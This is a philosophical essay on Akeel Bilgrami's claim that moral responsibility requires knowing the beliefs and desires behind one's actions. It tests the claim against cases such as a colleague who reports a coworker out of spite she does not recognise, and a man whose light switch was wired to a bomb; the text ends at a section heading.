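# Must responsible agents know their own beliefs and desires?

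## What it means to know one's own mind and to be responsible

Self-knowledge is knowledge of what one feels, thinks, believes or wants. A person is morally responsible for what she does when others may rightly praise or blame her for it. Philosophers mostly study the two separately, one in the theory of knowledge and the other in ethics. Akeel Bilgrami, who teaches at Columbia University, thinks this is a mistake. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010), a summary of his 2006 book, he argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the beliefs and desires that led to it. This report calls that the necessity claim. How demanding the claim is depends on what exactly such a person has to know, though at first it sounds modest, perhaps even obvious.

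### Why Nigel buys tomatoes

In *Agency and self-knowledge*, the philosopher Brie Gertler describes a woman called Nigella who wants to cook eggplant parmigiana but loathes buying groceries. She tells her brother Nigel that he should cook it tonight. Nigel is a terrible cook, and Nigella still plans to make the dinner herself, but she knows that once he intends to cook it, he will go out and buy the ingredients. Later in the chapter, Nigel buys tomatoes because he intends to make the dish and believes it needs them.

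Nigel's plan to make the dish and his belief that it contains tomatoes together explain the purchase, and neither would do so alone. He would have walked past the tomatoes if he had wanted to make the dish but thought it contained none, and he would have stayed at home if he had known the recipe but not wanted to cook. The American philosopher Donald Davidson called such a combination a "primary reason". According to notes on his "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", an agent's reason for doing something consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. This reason also causes the action. A simpler name for the combination is a belief-desire pair, if "desire" includes urges, plans like Nigel's and a sense of duty.

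The part about causes matters because people often have more reasons for an action than they act on. Suppose that Nigel would also like to see the woman who keeps the vegetable stall, and believes that she works on Thursdays. Now he has two pairs, each of which would make sense of his trip. Yet perhaps only one of them got him out of the house. Davidson's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents it, is that only causation can mark out the reason on which someone acted from the others that he merely had. (Both pairs may have played a part, of course. Then the truth about Nigel's motives is that they were mixed.)

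Nigel might know four different things about his errand. One is what he is doing. He knows that he is buying tomatoes, but he does not know that by the same act he is doing Nigella's shopping for her. So it always matters under which description someone knows his action.

He might also know that he believes the dish needs tomatoes. This is a fact about Nigel, even if the recipe calls for no tomatoes. And he might know whether he wants to make the dish, to see the stallkeeper, or both.

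Last, he might know which of these beliefs and desires moved him. This does not follow from the rest. Nigel could correctly list all his beliefs and desires, including those about the stallkeeper, and still be wrong about why he went to the market.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Philosophers call Nigel's belief that the dish needs tomatoes a first-order belief, because it is about the world. If Nigel also believes that he believes this, he has a second-order belief, one about his own mind. His belief that he wants to cook is second-order too, because it is about one of his desires. People can have first-order beliefs and desires without having second-order beliefs about them. A toddler, for example, can want a banana without having any belief about what she wants.

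Most philosophers since Descartes have thought that people stand in some special relation to their own first-order states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives two ways in which self-knowledge seems special: it is more secure than other knowledge, and people sometimes acquire it by a method that nobody else can use on them. Nigel has to look at the stall to find out whether it has tomatoes, but he does not seem to have to look at anything to find out that he wants some.

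Bilgrami tries to capture this special relation in two conditionals. In slightly plainer words than his, they are:

- **Self-intimation:** if someone believes or desires something, she believes that she does.
- **Authority:** if someone believes that she believes or desires something, then she does believe or desire it.

Self-intimation is the thesis that if one has a first-order state, such as a belief or desire, then one has the second-order belief that one has it. Authority is the converse thesis that if one has the second-order belief, then one has the first-order state. Neither implies the other, just as the fact that every spaniel is a dog does not imply that every dog is a spaniel.

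Authority requires that a person really have the beliefs and desires she thinks she has, and self-intimation requires that she not overlook any. Either can hold without the other. If Nigel wants his sister's approval without realizing it, but has every belief and desire he thinks he has, authority holds and self-intimation fails. If he has noticed all his beliefs and desires, but also sincerely thinks he wants to learn the cello when he doesn't, self-intimation holds and authority fails.

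Neither conditional looks true without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. In fact, she trusts her mother. She attributes to herself a distrust that she does not have and fails to recognise the trust that she does have, so her case refutes both conditionals. According to the encyclopedia, few if any philosophers today think that people are immune to either kind of failure across the whole of their minds. Bilgrami agrees that they are not. He starts from the unqualified conditionals and then restricts self-intimation to states tied to actions for which a person is answerable, and authority to beliefs and desires understood as commitments, which a person ought to live up to.

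The first conditional ends in "she believes that she does" rather than "she knows", which bears on the necessity claim. If Nigel wants to cook and believes that he wants to, his second-order belief is true, but a belief can be true by luck, and philosophers do not usually count such beliefs as knowledge. Bilgrami nevertheless calls states that meet the condition "self-known".

The other, more awkward detail is that the conditional does not cover which beliefs and desires moved Nigel. Even if he were perfectly self-intimating, he would know only what he believes and wants. "She knows the beliefs and desires that led to her action" has two readings. On the weaker reading, she knows that she has those beliefs and desires. On the stronger, she knows that they were the ones that led to her action. Self-intimation can establish only the weaker reading, but Gertler's paraphrase of Bilgrami, on which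 a responsible agent must "understand the attitudes that motivated" the action, fits the stronger at least as well.

The word "transparency" can also mislead, because philosophers use it for two different ideas. Bilgrami uses it for self-intimation, as does Bar-On (2007) in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, a review of Bilgrami's book of the same title. Many other philosophers use it for a way of finding out what one believes, an idea that goes back to a remark by Gareth Evans, quoted in Gertler (2011), *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*. Evans says that if someone asks him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to the same outward facts as if he had been asked whether there will be one. "The outward-looking method" is a safer label for this second idea. One can accept the method and reject self-intimation. Perhaps anyone who asks herself whether she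 expects a war can find out by thinking about armies and treaties, but it does not follow that everyone who expects a war has asked herself whether she does.

### Praise, blame and resentment

To be responsible for an action, in the sense that matters here, is to be open to justified praise, blame or resentment for it. This differs from the everyday sense in which a responsibility is a duty, as when someone says that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one. The definition requires that the reaction be justified because people also resent drivers who have done nothing wrong, and they curse printers. The fact that they resent someone doesn't show that the resentment is fair.

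Praise and blame need not be exactly symmetrical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes that minor wrongs can earn blame, while merely decent behaviour seems too little to earn praise. Some philosophers also doubt that praise and blame require the same capacities. Most of the literature is about blame, but a claim about responsibility in general has to hold for praise as well.

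The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson gave resentment its place in this subject. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) took up the old dispute over whether anybody could deserve blame if every event had a cause. He thought that both sides had lost sight of what it is like to deal with other people. If someone accidentally treads on a man's hand while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if she had done it out of contempt. But he will resent the contempt in a way that he will not resent the accident, because he minds the attitude towards him that her action shows. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and their relatives "reactive attitudes". The people affected by an action feel these attitudes, and others feel counterparts to them. Bystanders feel indignation on another's behalf, and the agent herself may feel guilt.

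Strawson then asked what makes people give up their resentment, and he sorted the pleas into two groups. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" excuse the injury, but the agent is still seen as a normal person who could be resented for something else. Pleas such as "He's only a child" imply that resentment and similar attitudes towards the agent don't make sense, either temporarily or permanently. People then take what Strawson called an "objective attitude" towards him, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train.

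### What an agent has to know

Philosophers usually place two conditions on responsibility. The agent must have had enough control over what she did, which the excuse "He was pushed" denies, and she must have been suitably aware of it, which "He didn't know" denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the second, the knowledge condition, with an example in which John presses a button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on the treadmill, and she falls and breaks her arm. Nobody forced John to press the button, so he meets the control condition. Whether he is to blame depends on his awareness, and there are four candidates for what he must have been aware of.

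John may need to be aware of what he is doing. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he ignored a warning sign. He may also need to be aware of the moral significance of his act, though philosophers disagree about whether he must think of it as wrong or need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as the harm to Mary. He may need to foresee the consequences as well. Some think he must have foreseen a broken arm, while others think it is enough that he foresaw some injury. Finally, he may need to believe that he had an alternative, though this is the most doubtful of the four requirements.

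The term "knowledge condition" is slightly misleading, as a case by the philosopher Gideon Rosen shows. A man named Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic that he bought from a chemist who is a notorious liar, known for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. Dorfman believes the powder is arsenic, and this time it is, but his evidence is too poor for him to know it. Hardly anyone would blame him less for that. Partly because of such cases, philosophers in this debate tend to write of awareness or true belief instead, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. If true belief about the arsenic is enough for responsibility, true belief about one's own desires should be enough too, so the gap between belief and knowledge in Bilgrami's first conditional does little damage to his argument.

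The four candidates all concern the act, its moral character, its results and the other options, not John's own motives. The nearest thing to an exception is a proposal by Carolina Sartorio, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent can be blameworthy if she is aware of acting from morally reproachable reasons, even if she does not think her action wrong overall. But Sartorio offers this as one way of being aware enough for blame, so her proposal does not imply that blame requires awareness of one's reasons.

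Strawson's later writings also suggest that responsible agents need not know their own attitudes. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, collects the conditions of responsibility that Strawson eventually listed. The three negative conditions are that the agent was under no overwhelming compulsion and lacked neither the resources nor the opportunity to act otherwise. The three positive conditions are that he knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences. Choosing in the light of one's attitudes means having them and acting on them. Strawson does not add that the agent must know what they are, and he thought the list about as complete as anyone could require.

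Bilgrami can find more support in a passage of *Freedom and Resentment* where Strawson says that people tend to lose their resentment when they think an agent's behaviour, or part of it, makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes. This sounds like the necessity claim. But Strawson groups this agent with people who have insane delusions or no moral sense, as cases in which ordinary relations break down. The passage does not easily extend to a sane adult who misreads one motive once.

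The necessity claim is stronger than the usual knowledge condition. In Bar-On's reconstruction, Bilgrami reasons that people are responsible for an action only if they know what they are doing, and that they know what they are doing only if they know the beliefs and desires that rationalise it, that is, make it reasonable from their point of view. The usual condition supports the first step, but the second needs a separate argument.

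Suppose Nigel takes tomatoes from another shopper's basket. He knows they are hers and that she will have to go without, and he could have asked the stallkeeper for more. On the usual view this is enough to blame him, but on Bilgrami's view we must also ask whether he knows what he wanted the tomatoes for.

The boundary is less clear for some wrongs than for others. Strawson points out that the injury in deliberate rudeness or an insult lies mainly or entirely in the attitude shown. If an agent must be aware of whatever makes her act wrong, then perhaps she must be aware of her attitude when that is what makes it wrong. The knowledge condition would then cover motives in cases of insults and slights. But it would not cover them in cases of stolen tomatoes or broken arms, and the necessity claim is about every action for which anyone is responsible.

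Whether this further knowledge is required is a separate question from why people give weight to reports of one's own mind, and the second question would remain even if the answer to the first were no. If Nigel says that he intends to cook tonight, "No you don't" would be an odd reply, as Gertler remarks of such statements in general. People give him a kind of authority about his intentions that they would not give him about the price of eggplants. This authority is weaker than authority in Bilgrami's sense, since people can defer to Nigel without thinking that he cannot be wrong. Philosophers disagree about where it comes from. Nigel may be better placed than others to know his own mind, he may be committing himself to a plan for which he must then answer, or it may simply be good manners to believe him.

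## A colleague who harms out of spite she does not recognise

Ann and Ben work in the accounts department of a furniture company. One morning Ben pays a supplier twice. He notices within the hour, gets the money back and tells Ann about it over lunch. The company has no rule about such mistakes, and people in the department usually let them pass. But Ann reports the mistake to their employer that afternoon, and Ben loses his bonus. When a friend asks her why, she says sincerely that an employer has a right to know what happens to his money.

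Ann is wrong about why she reported Ben's mistake. In January Ben got a promotion that Ann had hoped for, and since then she has wanted to see him humbled, though it has never occurred to her that she bears him any ill will. When another colleague, Carol, made the same mistake, Ann helped her recover the money and told nobody. If Ann had expected the employer to shrug off Ben's mistake, she would have kept quiet about that too.

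Two belief-desire pairs would each make sense of what she did:

- Ann wants to do her duty to her employer, and she believes that it is her duty to report Ben's mistake.
- Ann wants Ben to be humiliated, and she believes that reporting his mistake will humiliate him.

Ann has both pairs of beliefs and desires, but only the spiteful pair caused her to go. She correctly believes that she wants to do her duty, as Bilgrami's thesis of authority would lead us to expect, but she is mistaken in thinking that she went for that reason.

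There is less that Ann doesn't know about herself than one might think. She believes that the report will get Ben into trouble, and she knows that she believes it. What she has missed is her desire to hurt him and the fact that this desire moved her. A franker Ann might admit that she would enjoy seeing Ben lose his bonus, but insist that this had nothing to do with her visit to the employer. (People say this sort of thing quite often, and sometimes it is true.)

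Cases like this are ordinary. In *Hostile Affective States and Their Self-Deceptive Styles*, Vendrell Ferran (2023) treats it as common knowledge that envy, jealousy, resentment and hate tend to go with self-deception. If the necessity claim is true, Ben is not entitled to resent Ann for what she did to him, and many other people are not entitled to resent colleagues like her.

### From resentment to self-knowledge

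Bilgrami starts from Strawson's idea that blame and resentment presuppose that the agent acted freely. He adds that a free and accountable action presupposes self-knowledge, and he applies this to each such action, not just to agents in general. On his view, if Ben is justified in resenting the report, then Ann made it freely and knew of the beliefs and desires that led her to make it.

Bilgrami has a separate, shorter argument that we must know our own commitments. Someone who has a commitment must try to do better when she fails to live up to it, and nobody can try to live up to a commitment she does not know she has. But this argument does not apply to Ann's spite, which is a disposition to do things that hurt Ben. She does not think she ought to humiliate him, and she would be ashamed of the idea. So Bilgrami has to rely on the argument from responsibility to show that Ann must know about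 her spite if Ben is to resent her.

Two of his readers have set that argument out in numbered steps. Bar-On puts it in terms of freedom:

1. Free actions are actions for which others can hold us responsible.
2. Others can hold us responsible for an action only if we have special self-knowledge of what we are doing.
3. We have special self-knowledge of what we are doing only if we have it of the beliefs and desires that rationalise the action.
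4. So an action is free only if we have special self-knowledge of the beliefs and desires that rationalise it.

"Special" here means that the knowledge is of the direct, first-person sort that Ann has of her plans for the evening and that her friends lack. Jackman, in *Transparency, Responsibility, and Self-Knowledge*, leaves out both this word and freedom:

1. The reactive attitudes are justified only if the people they target know what they are doing.
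2. Knowing what one is doing requires knowing what one is thinking.
3. So the reactive attitudes are justified only if the people they target know what they are thinking.
4. The reactive attitudes are a non-negotiable part of our lives.
5. So our knowledge of our own thoughts is non-negotiable too.

The two versions share a core argument but differ over how to get from it to the conclusion that people do in fact know their own minds. Bar-On points out that one would have to add the premise that some of our actions are free, and that some philosophers will find this premise easier to doubt than the conclusion. Jackman instead adds the premise that people cannot give up the reactive attitudes.

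Jackman's bridge fits Strawson better than it fits Bilgrami, who calls Strawson complacent on this point. Bilgrami observes that alienated people often stop caring enough to resent anyone, and thinks someone could live a whole life that way. He therefore wants a justification for keeping the reactive attitudes, and finds it in the values they serve, such as friendship. Ann's case depends on whether Ben's resentment, in a world where resentment is common, requires Ann to know her own spite, not on whether humanity could do without resentment.

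### What Ann knows about her report

The usual knowledge condition supports the claim that someone who is to blame for an act knows what she is doing, and Ann meets this condition. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, excuse someone who sweetens tea without knowing that there is arsenic in the sugar, and someone who unknowingly fills a friend's car with gin from a petrol can. Ann has no such excuse, because she knows that she is reporting Ben's mistake and that he will probably suffer for it.

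It is harder to see why she must also know her motives. In a passage that Jackman quotes from the 2006 book, Bilgrami first says that people cannot justifiably resent an action if the agent does not know that she has acted in that way. He then writes that "from this emerges another related point", that they cannot justifiably resent it if she does not know the states that rationalise it. But the second point does not follow from the first alone, because Ann satisfies the first requirement and not the second. According to Bar-On, the two are connected because to know what one is doing is to know the reasons for which one is doing it.

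This idea has some merit. If a colleague asks Ann what she is doing, she can truthfully answer that she is going to report a double payment. A friend who knew her better might say that she is getting her own back. Both descriptions are true of the same act. But "getting her own back" implies a motive, since nobody gets her own back on a colleague purely from a sense of duty. Ann does not know that she is doing this, and she could not know it without knowing about her spite. So knowing the act under this description does require knowing the motive.

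If we describe Ann's action simply as reporting Ben, she can know what she is doing while being wrong about why. Similarly, a man standing at an open fridge can know that he opened it and have no idea what he wanted.

This is a serious problem for the argument, because "what she is doing" has to mean the same thing in both steps. If it means reporting Ben and getting him into trouble, then Ann plausibly must know what she is doing if Ben is to resent her, but she can know that without knowing her motives. If it means getting her own back, then she must know her motives to know what she is doing, but it is no longer obvious that Ben's resentment depends on her knowing this. The arsenic and gin cases do not help here, because the agent in them does not know what will happen to somebody else, and Ann does.

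Bilgrami would give up the necessity claim if he said that Ann is responsible for reporting Ben but not for taking revenge, though many people would find that verdict humane. Ann would then be responsible for an action that spite led her to perform, even though she does not know her motive.

The franker Ann, who admits that she would enjoy Ben's downfall, raises a different difficulty. She knows that she has the desire and denies only that it moved her. Self-intimation requires only that she believe she has it, so Bilgrami's conditional does not rule out Ben's resenting her. Yet he may not resent the original Ann, who did the same thing to him from the same motive. It is odd for so much to depend on whether she has noticed a desire that she would have dismissed as irrelevant anyway. Bilgrami could avoid this result by requiring that the agent also know which of her desires moved her. Neither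 Ann would then be responsible, but he would need a new argument.

The law offers Bilgrami less support than it may seem to. The British philosopher Thomas Baldwin, whose comments appeared with Bilgrami's summary, calls the argument "familiar enough" and traces it to *mens rea*, the guilty mind that a prosecutor usually has to prove. Baldwin takes this requirement to imply that the agent understood his own intentions and beliefs. But a guilty mind is ordinarily one that has the relevant intention or knowledge, and courts do not also ask whether the defendant had correctly identified it as his. They mostly ignore motives when they decide on guilt. A man who poisons his aunt for her house is still a murderer, even if he has persuaded himself that he did it out of mercy. Ann intended to report Ben, and if reporting a colleague were a crime, a prosecutor would not have to prove much more.

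Ohba (2010) remarks in a footnote to *Self-knowledge and Moral Agency* that the relation between the reactive attitudes and an agent's ability to explain her own behaviour may be more complicated than Bilgrami assumes. Ann explains her behaviour poorly, yet she seems a fitting target of resentment.

### Repressed motives

Bilgrami's final version of self-intimation has a long condition at the front. He formulates it for "intentional states", but for beliefs and desires it comes to this:

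A person knows that she has a belief or desire to the extent that others can justifiably have reactive attitudes towards it, or towards an action or conclusion that it helps, or could help, to rationalise.

He abbreviates the condition to "given agency". It includes conclusions as well as actions because people also criticise one another for what they infer. The last part of the condition matters for Ann because it covers resentment of the desire as well as the act. If Ben can justifiably resent Ann's spite, then Ann knows about her spite.

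Repressed motives seem to be counterexamples to self-intimation, because a man can act on a desire that he does not believe he has. Bilgrami uses the contrapositive of the conditional to answer such cases. Since the man does not know about the desire, other people cannot justifiably resent what it makes him do. The antecedent is therefore false, and the conditional does not imply that he knows. Jackman reports that Bilgrami treats the subconscious beliefs of Freudian theory in this way. They exist and cause actions, but people are not morally blameworthy for those actions.

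In a long footnote, Bilgrami says that a state "potentially" rationalises a blameworthy action only if it could do so with its present status, so repressed motives do not count. Suppose that Ann learns of her spite from a psychoanalyst and knowingly acts on it a year later. Ben could then resent her even by Bilgrami's standards. But her spite would first have had to change from unknown to known, so on Bilgrami's view this possibility does not mean that she ought to know about it now. An appendix to the book deals with how such a change comes about. According to Tekin's (2007) review of the book, Bilgrami thinks that people in psychoanalysis have to reach knowledge of their own minds by reasoning and inference, and that this kind of self-knowledge is not special.

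So no unknown motive, however well documented, can refute the conditional, because Bilgrami can always reply that the agent was not responsible. This may make the claim look empty. Imagine a doctor who says that his pills cure everyone who is really ill, and that any patient who fails to recover was not really ill. His claim is worthless unless he has some other way of telling who is really ill, such as a blood test, in which case it is bold and may well be false.

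Bilgrami's claim is trivial only if "justifiable" resentment means, by definition, resentment of people who know their motives, and he does not define it that way. He treats it as an open question whether people may resent someone who harms them without knowing her own mind, and he says that he argues for his answer. A single case of justified resentment at a motive the agent does not know she has would therefore refute his conditional. But the conditional does not help us decide whether Ann is such a case. It implies only that we cannot both excuse her ignorance of her spite and let Ben resent her for acting on it.

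"To the extent that" might also refer to degrees. In another sentence from the book that Jackman quotes, Bilgrami says that the reactive attitudes are justifiable only to the extent that one thinks self-knowledge is present, "whatever extent that may be, partial or complete". He also allows that self-deceived people are often half aware of what they are hiding. Perhaps Ann felt a small thrill on the stairs and took care not to think about it. If so, it seems sensible to blame her more than if she had felt nothing.

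But the blame that would remain for an Ann who felt nothing depends on what the scale measures. If it measures everything she knows about her act, she scores highly, because she knows what she did, to whom, and how it would harm him. Bilgrami would then agree with the usual view, on which knowing these things is enough for blame. If it measures only her knowledge of her spite, she scores zero, and Ben may not resent her at all. Appealing to degrees softens the necessity claim for people who half know their motives but leaves it unchanged for those who do not know them.

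Bar-On suggests a weaker reading on which Bilgrami's defence of self-knowledge merely resembles Strawson's defence of freedom. Compulsive behaviour does not show that nobody acts freely, and on this reading self-deception does not show that people generally fail to know their own minds. Both can be understood only as departures from a standard. A belief or desire counts as mine to the extent that I can be said to believe that I have it, so Ann's spite would be less than fully hers. Bar-On thinks that much of the book fits this reading, but that Bilgrami evidently wants the stronger claim that free agency requires self-knowledge. Ben would also take little comfort in learning that the desire that lost him his bonus was not fully Ann's.

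### Whether Ben may resent her spite

Bilgrami quotes a review of the book in which the philosopher Krista Lawlor objects that people do fault agents like Ann. Lawlor says that when someone who deceives herself harms another person out of spite, we blame her for being spiteful as well as for failing to notice the harm. That person is unaware of both the harm and her spite, so Ann, who is unaware only of her spite, has even less of an excuse.

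The objection is easiest to judge if we separate Ann's spite from her report. Suppose the company requires its staff to report every double payment. Then Ben cannot complain that Ann reported him. But when he finds out how she treated Carol, he may well feel that he still has a complaint, because Ann did the right thing in order to hurt him. Only her motive could justify his resentment, and philosophers who think that blame responds to the quality of a person's will would say that it does.

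*Involuntary Sins* (Adams 1985) independently supports Lawlor by defending the view that states of mind can themselves be blameworthy. If I am unjustly angry with you, my anger may strain our relations and keep me from thinking fairly about you. Adams holds that I am to blame for these consequences even if they come simply from my being angry, and not from anything I voluntarily did or failed to do.

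This does not quite settle Ann's case. Adams is arguing that a fault need not be voluntary, and people often know about anger they cannot help. His other example, self-righteousness, is closer to her case. It is hard to be thoroughly self-righteous and know it, since a man who saw this fault in himself would already have begun to think less well of himself. So if people are ever to blame for self-righteousness, they are usually to blame for something they have not noticed.

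Bilgrami replies to Lawlor that we do often resent people who harm us without knowing their own minds, but that we are not justified in doing so. This is a fair answer to an appeal to what people ordinarily feel, since people also resent the bearers of bad news. He could add that in real life spiteful people are usually at least slightly aware of their spite, so those who resent Ann may be assuming that deep down she knows. It is hard to be sure we have put this suspicion aside, even when the example stipulates that she has no idea.

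Still, he needs an argument that the resentment is unjustified, and he says he gives one at length in the book's third chapter. In the summary he states the verdict and adds that reaching it requires asking what justifies the reactive attitudes. His answer is the values they serve, which people can justify by pointing to further values, without ever reaching a foundation. But the fact that resentment needs a justification doesn't show that Ben's resentment lacks one. That depends on which values are relevant and what they support.

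Friendship is one of Bilgrami's own examples. Suppose that Ann and Ben had been friends. Friends care whether they wish each other well, and resentment is one way of caring. Between friends, then, it matters a good deal that Ann wanted to hurt Ben, even though she did not notice that she did. If she finally saw what she had done, one would expect her to apologise for it. She might add that she had not known she wanted to hurt him, but that would be a peculiar excuse. So by Bilgrami's own method, friendship seems to favour Lawlor.

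Fairness is a better value for Bilgrami to appeal to. Because Ann did not know she had the desire, she could not resist it, set it aside before making up her mind, or ask a colleague with no grudge to decide for her. Bilgrami says that his view seems to rule out any moral counterpart to strict liability, the legal rule by which a court can convict someone of certain offences whether or not he was at fault. A court may have grounds for fining a butcher who sells bad meat that he had every reason to think was good, but it would be unfair of his customers to think him wicked.

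Ann, however, is not much like the butcher. He had no reason to stop selling, as far as he could tell. Ann knew that the report would hurt Ben, that he had already put the mistake right, and that nobody required her to say anything. These facts gave her a reason to keep quiet, and she could have seen that reason without knowing about her spite. So one can reject moral strict liability and still blame her. The appeal to fairness has more force if the company did require the report, because then her spite is all that Ben can hold against her. At most, the appeal shows that it is unfair to resent her motive, whereas the necessity claim would also rule out resentment at her harmful and unnecessary act.

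### How many acts would be left

Gertler also raises an objection that does not depend on what anyone thinks of Ann. People often do not know what motivates their decisions, and they sometimes invent motives that make their choices look reasonable or support a flattering self-image. Bilgrami does not deny this, but claims that people would not be responsible for what they did in such cases. Gertler replies that, if so, we may be responsible for far fewer of our actions than we ordinarily assume.

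The objection applies to gratitude as much as to resentment. Carol is grateful to Ann for helping her to recover the money. Suppose Ann thinks she helped because Carol is under pressure at home, but really helped because she is lonely and wants Carol to like her. If Ann must know her own desires to be responsible, Carol's gratitude is unjustified, just as Ben's resentment is. The employer would make the same mistake if he thanked Ann for her honesty. The size of the problem depends on how often people misread their motives, which is a question for psychologists. But even a moderate amount of self-deception would mean that people are not responsible for much of what they do at work.

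Bilgrami could accept this, since he has already said that some common kinds of resentment are unjustified. But it fits poorly with his aim of defending the reactive attitudes against determinists who think that, because every action has causes, we should stop resenting wrongdoers and treat them as people in need of repair. The necessity claim implies that Ann is in need of repair. The more often people misread their own motives, the closer Bilgrami comes to the determinists' practical advice, even though he rejects their reason for it.

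The necessity claim also excuses some surprising people. Suppose another colleague, Dan, knows that he hates Ben and reports him for that reason. The claim implies that Ben may resent Dan but not Ann, even though she did the same thing and thought well of herself while doing it.

If the necessity claim is true, Ann is presumably not responsible for deceiving herself about her spite either. She presumably had a motive for this too, such as wanting to believe that she is fair-minded, and the deception would not work if she knew that this was why she overlooked her spite. Bilgrami therefore cannot blame her for it, as we might blame someone who ignores a warning sign for not knowing about the danger, unless she had earlier knowingly passed up a chance to find out. Perhaps her friend said that she was being hard on Ben, and Ann changed the subject because she did not want to hear it. Some self-deceived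 people have a moment like this in their past, but there is no reason to think that they all do.

Bilgrami might instead restrict his claim to attitudes that people are conscious of and endorse. Gertler thinks his account applies most naturally to these attitudes. But hardly anyone doubts that people know about them, so the restricted claim would add little. It would also not cover Ann's spite, which she neither notices nor endorses.

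A weaker claim may keep what is attractive in Bilgrami's idea. McGeer (2007) argues that someone who lacks first-person authority also lacks the capacity to think and act as a rational, responsible, self-directed human being. This makes self-knowledge a condition of being a responsible agent, but one can accept it without holding that a responsible agent knows the motive for every responsible act. Ann has the capacity for self-knowledge. She knows that she dislikes the new software, that she believes the rent is going up and that she intends to leave at five, although she did not recognise her spite towards Ben.

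A similar choice arises in the debate about what wrongdoers must know about their acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that an agent need only have the capacity to be aware of the features that make her act wrong. If the same holds for motives, Ann is responsible for what she does and toddlers are not. Self-knowledge would still matter to responsibility, since a person who could never tell what she wanted could not answer for her conduct. But Bilgrami could not accept this, because he says that each free and accountable action is self-known.

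### Whether causes could do the work

Suppose Bilgrami is right that responsible agents know the beliefs and desires behind their actions. Many philosophers think that a mental mechanism produces this knowledge. On what Bilgrami calls the causal-perceptual account, Ann's desire to leave at five causes her to believe that she has this desire, and her belief counts as knowledge because the mechanism that produced it is reliable. The account resembles an account of perception because the desire is distinct from the belief it causes, though Ann does not have to literally look inward.

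Bilgrami objects that mechanisms can break down whether or not the person is responsible for what she does. If self-knowledge depended on a mechanism, a fault in it could leave Ann unaware of one of her desires even when she was fully responsible for acting on it. Bilgrami thinks this is impossible, and concludes that a mechanism does not explain self-knowledge.

Baldwin finds this unpersuasive. Davidson already requires the belief and desire to cause the action, and a sensible causal theorist can add a second causal link. On this view, Ann acts as a rational agent only if her belief and desire also cause her to believe that she has them. If the second link breaks, she has not acted as a responsible agent, so breakdowns of the mechanism and failures of responsibility coincide after all. Baldwin points out that the causal theorist then gets the required self-knowledge "for free", the phrase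 Bilgrami uses for his own account.

Bilgrami replies that he never meant to exclude causes from agency. They may even be built into it, but they do not explain why responsible agents know their own minds. The link between responsibility and self-knowledge is, he writes, "simply not hostage to causality". His Strawsonian reason is that we cannot first identify the causes that make for responsible action and then decide whom to resent, because we need the practice of resenting and excusing people to identify those causes at all. Baldwin's theorist must say which causal links agency requires, and on Bilgrami's view she can do so only by relying on the norms she hoped to do without. Bilgrami adds in a note that responsible agents would know their own minds even in a world where their beliefs and desires did not cause their beliefs about those states.

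Bilgrami has a point about the order of explanation. The reliability of the second causal link doesn't explain why responsible agency should require it. Baldwin's theorist could say that people may resent only those who know their motives, but that is Bilgrami's own explanation, so she has borrowed the requirement from him. But she has an advantage in explaining how the requirement is met. If Ann's desires had no effect on her beliefs about them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs kept turning out to be true. Bilgrami would deny that it is a coincidence, since he thinks that a desire that figures in responsible action is by its nature known to the agent. Ann's spite casts doubt on whether desires have such a nature.

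Baldwin grants Bilgrami that responsible agency requires self-knowledge and argues only that a causal theorist can accommodate the requirement. Ann's spite caused the report without causing her to believe that she was spiteful, so the causal theorist Baldwin describes would have to conclude, with Bilgrami, that she was not responsible for it. If Ben is right to resent her, they are both mistaken. Bilgrami's remark about mechanisms is then truer than he wanted, because self-knowledge can fail in someone who is responsible for what she does.

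## A light switch wired to a bomb: how much must be known

Eric comes home one evening and turns on the light. Somebody wired the switch to a bomb while he was out, and the explosion kills a room full of people. The case is Jackman's, with the name added. Jackman concludes that the man triggered the explosion but is not to blame for it, which seems right. Eric might say for the rest of his life that he killed those people, but nobody could fairly resent him for it.

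Jackman uses the case to ask how much self-knowledge Bilgrami's argument can require. If Eric can be ignorant of the most important fact about what he did, perhaps responsible people can also be ignorant of much of what they think.

### One act under several descriptions

Someone can do a terrible thing with his own hand and be free of blame. The usual explanation is that one act has many descriptions, as Nigel's trip to buy tomatoes did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells a milder example from Davidson, in which he flips a switch, turning on the light and also alerting a burglar. On his view, "flipping the switch", "turning on the light" and "alerting the burglar" all describe one action, but only the first two describe something he did intentionally. Davidson was following the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who had pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that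 an agent may know an action under some of its descriptions and not under others.

Eric knew his act as turning on the light, and there is nothing wrong with turning on a light. He did not know it as triggering an explosion. (Some philosophers would rather say that he did two things, one by doing the other. It makes no difference to whether he is to blame.)

An agent can know his act under the description he would give if asked and still not be to blame for it. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, discusses a case of Neil Levy's in which a grandfather gives Betty peanut butter for lunch. Nobody has told him about her allergy, and she ends up in the emergency room. He acted freely and intentionally, he knew that it was peanut butter, and giving it to her was wrong. But he is not to blame, because he did not know that it was wrong or that it would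 harm her.

The agent must therefore know her act under a description that shows what is wrong with it, since "she must know what she is doing" is too vague. In the grandfather's case, one such description is "giving Betty something that will make her ill." For Ann, "getting Ben into trouble over nothing" would be enough, and she knew she was doing that.

### Thoughts about water

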